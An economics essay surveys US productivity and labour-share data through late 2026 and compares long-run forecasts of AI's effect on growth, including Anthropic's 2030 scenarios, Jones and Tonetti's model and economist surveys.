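The latest official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November. Output per hour in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, as output rose 3.7 per cent and hours 0.1 per cent. The table also includes manufacturing averages through the second quarter, from the Bureau's August release.

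| Growth in output per hour, % a year | Nonfarm business | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 2.2 (since 1947) | 2.1 (since 1987) |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6 | 0.3 |

Productivity growth has risen by 0.7 percentage points since the 2010s, but only to its postwar average, so it counts as a recovery rather than an acceleration under Nordhaus's first test.

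In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in manufacturing was only 0.6 per cent above its 2017 level, while in nonfarm business as a whole it was 22 per cent above its 2017 level. The Bureau measures manufacturing output differently, so the two series are not strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A single quarter's figure deserves little weight because it may be revised. The Bureau first put second-quarter growth at 1.4 per cent and now puts it at 2.1 per cent, and it will revise the third-quarter figures on 8 December. Estimates for whole years also change. In February 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research. The official figure is now 2.3 per cent.

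### Labour's record-low share

Workers received 53.0 per cent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The Bureau's index numbers imply that they received about 56.5 per cent in 2017. The rest of income, which Nordhaus counted as capital's share, has therefore grown by about 0.4 percentage points a year, almost exactly the rate he found for nonfarm business after 2000. At that rate, capital's share would reach 80 per cent around 2110.

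The test still passes, then, but there is no sign of a faster rise over the period as a whole. The drop over the past year looks more dramatic, and its cause can be found in the same release. Labour's share is hourly pay divided by the value of an hour's output, so:

change in labour's share = pay growth − output price growth − productivity growth

Over the year to the third quarter, this gives 4.5 − 4.1 − 2.1, a fall of about 1.7 per cent (1.6 using unrounded figures). Productivity growth was ordinary. More notably, prices rose almost as fast as pay.

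Labour's share was about 53.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 54.0 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. It then fell by a full percentage point in six months. In the second quarter, output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0 per cent, and profits and other non-labour income per unit of output rose at 13.2 per cent. Firms could hardly have replaced enough workers with machines in one quarter to explain the fall. A much simpler explanation is that prices jumped and wages have not yet caught up, in which case the fall could reverse.

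Revisions are also large compared with the yearly trend. In September, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second-quarter share at 52.8 per cent, but the November figures imply about 53.4.

The longer decline has several possible causes. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) lists automation, weaker trade unions and the move of manufacturing jobs abroad. Nordhaus warned in 2015 that economists did not understand the rise in capital's share well enough to link it to information technology, and they still do not.

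Wages again fail his test. Hourly pay, adjusted for the price of what workers produce, has risen by about 1.5 per cent a year since 2017. That is the same rate as in the slow period after 2000 and well below productivity growth of 2.2 per cent.

### Computing's share of income

A singularity in Nordhaus's model requires computing's share of income to grow while its price falls. In the United States, computing's share of business income has instead fallen from about 4.3 per cent in the dot-com boom to 3.0 per cent, which Jones takes as evidence of weak links.

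The size of the decline gives a rough estimate of the elasticity. Over 25 years, spending on computing fell by about 1.5 per cent a year relative to other spending. That rate should equal (1 − elasticity) × the yearly fall in relative prices. If prices fell by 10 per cent a year, as Byrne and Corrado estimated, the elasticity is about 0.85. With the official figure of 4 per cent, it is about 0.6.

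Both numbers are well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks. They are probably too high for a fixed set of tasks, because computers also took over new tasks during those years.

Nordhaus, however, found that computers' share of consumption grew from about 2.0 to 2.6 per cent in the decade after 2000, which fits an elasticity of 1.25. Households may have found new uses for computers faster than firms did. Either way, a share this small limits how much computing can add to growth, and there is no sign so far that spending on AI is coming to dominate the economy.

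### AI exposure and productivity by sector

If AI caused the recent pickup in productivity growth, productivity should have risen most where AI can do the most work. *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, Scott Davis's analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses an index of how well AI can perform each industry's tasks. Output per hour in the three most exposed US sectors (information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services) has grown by 3.7 per cent a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7 per cent in the rest of the economy. These sectors account for 16 per cent of hours worked but 40 per cent of productivity gains.

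If those sectors had grown no faster than the others, total productivity growth would have been roughly half a percentage point lower. That is close to an upper limit for AI's direct effect in these sectors, because software and professional services were already important sources of growth before ChatGPT.

Davis tried to address this problem by looking at Europe, where the same industries are equally exposed but people use AI less. For the European Union as a whole, he found no relationship between exposure and productivity growth. Among individual countries, the relationship was stronger where people used Anthropic's Claude more, and the United States fitted this pattern. This is better evidence than the US comparison alone, though countries that use a lot of AI may also have stronger software industries for other reasons.

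*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) compares industries by the share of firms that report using AI. Industries where that share was 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 percentage points faster from late 2023 to mid-2025. But AI use accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in productivity growth between industries, and only 3 per cent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s.

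The second comparison is more informative about the pickup because an industry that has always improved quickly does not count as evidence for AI. It also covers differences in industry size, which add noise. Çakır Melek and Miller found that gains were less widespread than in the 2010s, even though total growth had doubled. The weakest industries, which make up about 64 per cent of the economy, added nothing on balance.

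Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago made a similar comparison in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. Sectors that used more AI tended to raise their contributions by more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail trade is the main exception, with a large productivity gain and little AI use. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, but Syverson warns against leaving out a sector just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

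He also thinks AI is unlikely to have started the pickup in productivity growth on its own, because the pickup began in mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small. AI may have helped sustain it since.

Verschuere and Cameron report that AI exposure explains about 70 per cent of the differences in productivity gains between sectors. They built the exposure measure themselves and treat output above the pre-2022 trend as a sign of AI's effect. They also work for a trading firm that may hold shares in AI companies. The other studies find much weaker relationships, so the 70 per cent figure is hard to accept without a replication.

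**Labour productivity and TFP.** The most useful study for telling the models apart is a poster by Pabilonia, Meyer and Sveikauskas of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *AI Exposure and Industry Productivity Growth* compares 59 industries from 2021 to 2024, measuring exposure by the share of tasks that workers could finish in less than half the time with a language model. Output per hour grew clearly faster in more exposed industries, but TFP did not grow significantly faster. These industries also added more capital per worker, especially information processing equipment.

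This is what we would expect if only computing were improving. Firms bought more computing, and their workers produced more with it. But the period is short and ends before AI agents came into wide use. The sample of 59 industries may also be too small to detect a modest rise in TFP growth.

Evidence from individual firms gives more support to a TFP effect. ITIF, a US technology think tank, summarises a study covering 2018 to 2024, which found that productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at firms that hired AI workers more quickly. This was true of both TFP and sales per worker. These gains can't simply be added up across the economy, because a successful firm may take sales from its rivals.

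*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US corporate executives. According to Imas, their answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 per cent in finance and high-skill services and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Such gains would be a noticeable part of the 2.3 per cent growth that year. In another survey, of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect from AI on productivity over the previous three years.

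### Other explanations for the pickup

Investment could also explain the pickup, since more servers per worker raise output per hour even if the servers are no better. But computing accounts for only about 3 per cent of business income, so its quantity would have to grow about 23 percentage points a year faster than in the 2010s to explain the whole 0.7-point pickup. AI chips may have multiplied that fast, but they were a small part of all computing equipment when the pickup began. The investment boom can therefore explain more of the growth in 2025 and 2026 than in 2022 and 2023.

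The business cycle could also explain the recent productivity growth. Firms hired rapidly after the pandemic, which lowered output per hour, and productivity recovered as hiring slowed. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) describes the recent growth partly as a reversal of that slump. Economists usually compare one business-cycle peak with the next to remove such swings, but the current cycle has not ended. Syverson adds that workers changed jobs and people started businesses at unusually high rates during the pandemic, which may have moved workers to better firms.

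National productivity can also rise because workers move between industries. If a worker leaves a restaurant that produces $30 of output per hour of work for a software company that produces $150, the national average rises even though neither business has improved. The industry studies reduce this problem by measuring growth within each industry, but firms in the same industry also differ widely, so movement between them can still affect the results.

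Official figures can understate productivity growth when companies first adopt a new technology and overstate it later. Suppose a company assigns five of its 100 workers to reorganise its work around AI. Its sales fall while its hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops, even though those five workers are building something of lasting value. When the reorganisation later raises sales, the figures include the extra sales but not the investment behind them, so measured productivity growth is too high. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson reports that, for earlier technologies, the period of understatement could last well over a decade.

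Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures would not mean that AI has failed, and strong ones could partly reflect investments from years ago. This makes the theory hard to test with productivity data alone.

Official figures may also understate gains from free or fast-improving consumer products. Nordhaus argued that these products matter little, because consumers bought only about a quarter of information technology, worth roughly 2.5 per cent of GDP. He calculated that if official figures understated its improvement by 10 per cent a year, they would understate national productivity growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, ten times as much. That is not trivial next to a pickup of 0.7 points, although he considered 10 per cent an extreme assumption.

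### Which models fit the data

Manufacturing productivity has barely changed in nine years, which is clearly inconsistent with machines in every industry already improving as fast as computers.

A small improvement in all sectors is harder to rule out. An extra 0.4 percentage points of TFP growth a year everywhere would eventually raise growth by 0.7 points, the same as the observed pickup. The national figures are consistent with either this or a larger gain in a few sectors. The industry figures fit a larger gain in a few sectors better, because the gains are concentrated, and industries exposed to AI added equipment without a clear rise in TFP growth.

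Improvement in computing alone therefore fits the record best so far, but the first years of economy-wide improvement could look the same. Çakır Melek and Miller point out that the gains from earlier information technology also appeared in a few industries before spreading. It is even harder to tell from the evidence whether machines will eventually do nearly all work, because the paths in Jones and Tonetti's model look almost the same for decades either way.

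Faster TFP growth in construction, health care and manufacturing would be much stronger evidence of economy-wide improvement than another good quarter for the whole economy. If computing's share of income rose well above its dot-com peak while the price of computing kept falling, that would suggest that AI systems were taking over a large amount of paid work.

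## Baselines and long-run projections compared

Productivity data up to late 2026 fit several very different futures, so long-run projections still depend mostly on their assumptions. The table lists those assumptions for six projections, along with the growth rates the economists report.

| Projection | Baseline growth a year | Income shares | Elasticity of substitution | What improves | Growth by date | Final state |
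|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 4.3%, world total | Raw labour 25%, computers 2%, other capital 50% | 1 | Computer prices halve every two years and machines replace workers | No dates in the equation | 45% a year |
| Acemoglu | Any (he estimates only the addition) | Labour 53.5%, adjusted for exposure | Not used, since task weights stay fixed | Costs on 4.6% of tasks | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year for ten years | TFP 0.66% higher, then baseline growth |
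| Trammell and Korinek, full automation | 1.8% per person | Capital 33%, rising to 95% | 1 between fixed inputs and everything else | Machines take over all work while TFP keeps growing by 1.2% a year | No dates | 24% a year |
| Davidson and colleagues | About 2% | Labour 60% | 1 | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks | Infinite output after about six years | Singularity |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends | 2.0% per person | Capital 42% in 2023 | 0.3 between tasks | Machines in every industry, at the past pace | Slightly above 2% until 2040, about 2.5% by 2060 | 0.5% a year, 19% a year or explosive, depending on the last human tasks |
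| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry's pace | 2.0% per person, jumping to 4.2% at the start | Capital 42% in 2023 | 0.3 between tasks | Machines in every industry, as fast as computers | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040, infinite income before 2060 | Explosive, or 0.5% a year if some tasks always need people |

### Same words, different measures

Hanson's baseline of 4.3 per cent is the growth rate of total world output. It includes population growth of 1.5 per cent, so output per person grows by 2.8 per cent. Jones and Tonetti start from growth of 2 per cent per person and assume that population grows by 1 per cent, which makes total growth about 3 per cent.

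Korinek and colleagues also assume baseline growth of 2 per cent a year, but for total US output. The labour force grows by 0.33 per cent a year and output per worker by 1.67 per cent. Without any acceleration from AI, total output would rise from 100 in 2026 to 161 in 2050 at their rate, and to 203, about a quarter more, at Jones and Tonetti's.

Income shares are just as easy to confuse. Hanson's 25 per cent for labour excludes the return on education and training, and he treats his shares as lower bounds on what each input earns. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the 5 per cent that does not go to capital goes to land and other natural resources, so labour's share is close to zero.

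The elasticities also differ in what they measure. Hanson's value of one is for substitution between broad inputs such as labour and computers, while Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is for substitution between tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can completely replace people within each task.

Economists can also calculate growth rates differently. Hanson's 45 per cent is a continuous rate, which is lower than the equivalent annual rate. Older commentary may also quote figures that have since changed. For example, Coey cites a gain of 4 per cent by 2040 from the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, but the figure in the March version is about 3 per cent.

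### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues avoid most of these problems by producing slow and fast growth from a single model. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published their scenarios in September 2026. Charles Jones, one of the five economists, has co-written some of the slowest projections as well as some of the fastest.

All three scenarios assume 2 per cent growth without AI, a labour share of 60 per cent and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios or present them as predictions.

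| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
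| **GDP in 2030 compared with no AI** | **+1.6%** | **+8.3%** | **+32.4%** |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The effect on productivity comes from Hulten's theorem, applied task by task:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of work AI can affect × share of that work using AI × productivity gain

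The calculation expresses the productivity gain as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 123 per cent counts as 0.80 and one of 35 per cent as 0.30. The extreme scenario gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or about 14 per cent. The modest one gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.7 per cent. The results differ 20-fold, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms buy the machines that automated work needs. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI. By ordinary growth accounting, the extra capital adds a little over 20 per cent to output, while higher unemployment takes away about 5 per cent.

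The projected effects on GDP and wages depend on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in what capital earns. They acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at past rates would allow, but point out that a world market finances data centres and that companies can build them in a year or two. Under this assumption, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 32 per cent higher than without AI. If the capital stock grew by only 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in earnings, GDP would be 21 per cent higher and the average wage 9 per cent lower. With unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43 per cent higher and the average wage 30 per cent higher.

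In the extreme scenario, at the central setting, total labour income is only 0.5 per cent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 per cent higher. Wages are 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, and 34 per cent higher in all other jobs.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 per cent of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or about 1.4 per cent of all work. In the fastest scenario, this share reaches 30 per cent by the start of 2030, about a 20-fold increase in three and a half years. The share grows ninefold in the substantial scenario and threefold in the modest one.

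A 20-fold increase would be extraordinarily fast for businesses, given that only 18 per cent of US firms used AI at all in late 2025. But the modest scenario assumes the share of work AI can affect will grow only from 14 to 20 per cent, which looks too low given how quickly AI systems have improved. The substantial scenario is easier to defend than either extreme, and it already implies faster growth than in any year of the dot-com boom.

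US adults expect something similar. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 of them in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 per cent higher in 2030, and half of the results were between 3 and 19 per cent.

The model includes no advances in robotics, so physical work stays with people. In the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because extra research takes decades to have its full effect. Korinek and colleagues regard this figure as a lower bound, since the model also leaves out any feedback from new ideas to further automation.

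In this model, growth of 15 per cent could not last without robots. Workers in non-cognitive jobs earn about 23 per cent of national income. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, and capital were available at today's rate of return, the model implies that output would rise to a limit of (0.60 / 0.226)², or about seven times its level without AI. At the extreme scenario's final growth rate, the economy would reach that limit in the early 2040s.

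Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicised the extreme scenario at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026. Financial Express reported his figure of $44.4 trillion for US GDP in 2030, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, both at 2025 prices. It also reported that AI would perform almost all knowledge work in the extreme scenario, but in the paper AI performs about half, and does 90 per cent of that half without a person.

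### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, run from October 2025 to February 2026. The median economist expected total US GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. The working paper of the same title gives 2.5 per cent as the median for every group, and compares it with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run.

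The economists expected AI to improve. For 2030, they gave an average probability of 47 per cent to moderate progress, in which AI can complete five-day coding tasks and run research laboratories with some supervision. They gave 14 per cent to rapid progress, in which AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

Even in the rapid case, their median forecast was only 3.5 per cent annual growth. US GDP in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion, or 25 per cent higher. Their 80 per cent range for annual growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 per cent, which excludes double-digit growth.

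Several economists pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population or trade wars to hold back growth. Some also mentioned war or social collapse, which would explain why the range extends down to 1 per cent.

These reasons justify a slow start better than they justify a forecast of 3.5 per cent growth in 2050, two decades after such robots arrive. With Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity of substitution of 0.3, infinitely productive machines in 95 per cent of the economy would raise output 3.6-fold. Spread over 20 years, that increase alone would add more than 6 percentage points to annual growth. A forecast of 3.5 per cent therefore implies that firms will leave most of the new machines' potential unused for a generation, or that something else will go badly wrong.

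This is partly because the survey question was about total GDP. In the rapid case, the economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent by 2050, so output per worker would grow about half a percentage point a year faster than output per adult. The survey also closed in February 2026, so the answers do not reflect later progress in AI.

### Moll and Imas against double-digit growth

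People who work in AI often predict far higher growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several examples. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" suggests annual growth of 30 per cent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a post to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the post.

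Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 per cent a year. His words could also describe slower growth, since two doublings in a decade require only 15 per cent a year.

They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. They are very optimistic about the technology and accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth once capital can replace labour, but they doubt that better AI would change the whole economy so soon.

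One recommended approach is to ask first how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year. If growth stayed at 2 per cent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 per cent over the next ten for income to double. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

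This exercise helps catch careless predictions, but it is weak evidence about what will happen, because most people in 1800 would have found today's incomes just as hard to imagine.

The stronger part of their case is a list of five conditions that they say double-digit growth requires:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI can produce.
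- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas argue that all five conditions must hold, but some models reach double-digit growth without the last one, explosive progress in technology. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent with almost no contribution from research. Potlogea and Ho report growth above 20 per cent in GATE, where TFP outside computing never improves. Explosive progress in technology matters much less for reaching such growth for a few years than for sustaining it.

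The extreme scenario and GATE both pass 10 per cent growth with AI doing around 30 per cent of work, but only if AI reaches that share within a few years. Moll and Imas's claim is therefore most convincing as a claim about how quickly firms will change the way they work.

They have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year to 2033. The bet tests only the most dramatic predictions, because they would win it even if growth were 12 per cent, which would contradict their own expectation.

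### Temporary gains and double counting

Forecasters at banks and consultancies usually estimate how much AI will add to productivity over about ten years. People often make two mistakes when they compare these estimates with long-run growth rates.

Treating a ten-year productivity gain as a permanent growth rate can overstate AI's long-run effect. *Modelling AI’s macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) presents a forecast by the consultancy Oxford Economics that generative AI will make the US economy 3.5 per cent more productive over the next decade and 4.5 per cent more productive in the long run. The ten-year gain is equivalent to 0.34 percentage points a year. Continuing at that rate until 2050 would give a gain of 8.6 per cent, almost twice the long-run forecast.

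Their scenarios for the world economy show the same pattern. World growth in the 2030s averages 2.4 per cent a year in the baseline and close to 3 per cent if firms adopt AI faster. The extra growth then fades as adoption nears its limit. If faster adoption also causes lasting unemployment, growth averages 2.8 per cent, because households spend less. If AI falls short of expectations, growth is around 2.2 per cent.

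Treating a temporary rise in growth as permanent matters more when the estimated rise is larger. Goldman Sachs estimates that widespread adoption of AI could raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. If output starts at 100 in 2026 and baseline growth is 2 per cent a year, growth of 3.5 per cent for ten years and 2 per cent afterwards would raise output to 186 by 2050. Growth of 3.5 per cent throughout would raise it to 228.

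Even 186 is higher than Goldman Sachs's own forecast implies. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani expect AI to add only 0.4 percentage points to annual US GDP growth by 2034. They explain the gap by noting that their existing forecasts already assume continued innovation, and that investment in information technology has been the main source of productivity growth in large economies for 20 to 30 years. They also expect productivity growth from other sources to keep slowing.

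If growth were 0.4 points higher for ten years, output in 2050 would be 167. The same research can therefore appear to support 167, 186 or 228. The largest figure quoted is often the least suitable. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the Goldman Sachs estimate as 1.5 points of excess growth a year, so readers may add it to the 2 per cent baseline.

The economists' survey figure of 2.5 per cent and Oxford Economics' world baseline of 2.4 per cent are both total growth rates that already include AI. Adding a separate AI effect to either would count it twice.

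Anthropic's scenarios may have a milder version of this problem. In their path without AI, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 1 per cent a year, roughly its postwar average, and much of that postwar growth came from earlier computers and software. If AI replaces software progress that would have happened anyway, the gain from AI is smaller than in the scenarios. But if ideas are getting harder to find, economic growth without AI might fall below 2 per cent, which would make the gain larger.

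### One starting point for every forecast

The next table applies a range of growth rates to the same economy, with total output of 100 in 2026.

| Constant growth rate | Output in 2036 | Output in 2050 | Who uses a similar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 | 161 | Korinek and colleagues, without AI |
| 2.5% | 128 | 181 | Median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute survey |
| 3.5% | 141 | 228 | The same economists, with rapid AI progress |
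| 4.5% | 155 | 288 | Moll and Imas |
| 10% | 259 | 985 | Low end of Amodei's range |
| 15% | 405 | about 2,860 | High end of Amodei's range |

The last column shows what would happen if each rate stayed constant until 2050, which nobody named in the table predicts. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent in the final year but averages about 10 per cent over the three and a half years before 2030.

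Accelerating growth can also look modest for a long time. If machines everywhere began to improve at the computer industry's pace in 2026, as in Jones and Tonetti's faster run, income per person would at first grow by 4.2 per cent a year, close to Moll and Imas's figure. By 2050, it would be a little over five times its 2026 level, equivalent to constant growth of about 7 per cent a year.

The projections also use different baselines. From a common starting point, Hanson's growth rate before machine workers, 4.3 per cent, would take world output to 281 in 2050. Moll and Imas's 4.5 per cent, which they describe as massive for a rich country, gives almost the same result, 288. Hanson's rate includes faster population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries.

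Adding up output over several years makes the gaps look even larger. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) compares forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 per cent to annual growth, and puts the gap between them at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. This appears to be a ten-year total. If US output grew by 30 per cent a year from about $31 trillion in 2026, it would reach roughly $330 trillion in 2035, and the gap in that year alone would be about $290 trillion.

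### The assumption that matters most

The choice of baseline explains very little of the spread. Output in 2050 is 150 under the official long-run forecast of 1.7 per cent annual growth and 181, about a fifth higher, under the economists' forecast of 2.5 per cent. By comparison, output in 2050 is almost 18 times as high with 15 per cent annual growth as with 2 per cent.

The elasticity of substitution affects projected growth less than its prominence in the debate suggests. In Jones and Tonetti's model, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds only about one percentage point to growth at the historical pace of automation. Two of Anthropic's scenarios use the same elasticity of 0.5 but produce growth of 2.4 and 15.4 per cent.

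Most of the spread in the projections comes from how much human work machines take over, and how quickly. Between Anthropic's modest and extreme scenarios, the share of work done with AI rises 7.5-fold, while the productivity gain on that work rises less than threefold. On a logarithmic scale, the share of work accounts for two-thirds of the difference in TFP between the two scenarios. It accounts for an even larger part of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

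The same assumption separates the slow and fast projections that Charles Jones has co-written. Historically, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks in US private business each year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI takes over more than 8 per cent of the remaining human work each year between mid-2026 and 2030. Machines do nearly everything in the final state of Hanson's model, where growth is 45 per cent, and in that of Trammell and Korinek's example, where growth is 24 per cent.

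Growth forecasts depend on how quickly AI is put to use as well as how capable it becomes. The economists who forecast 3.5 per cent growth were told to assume that robots could do nearly all industrial work by 2030. They disagreed with people like Amodei mainly about how long firms, power grids and governments would take to adapt to such machines.
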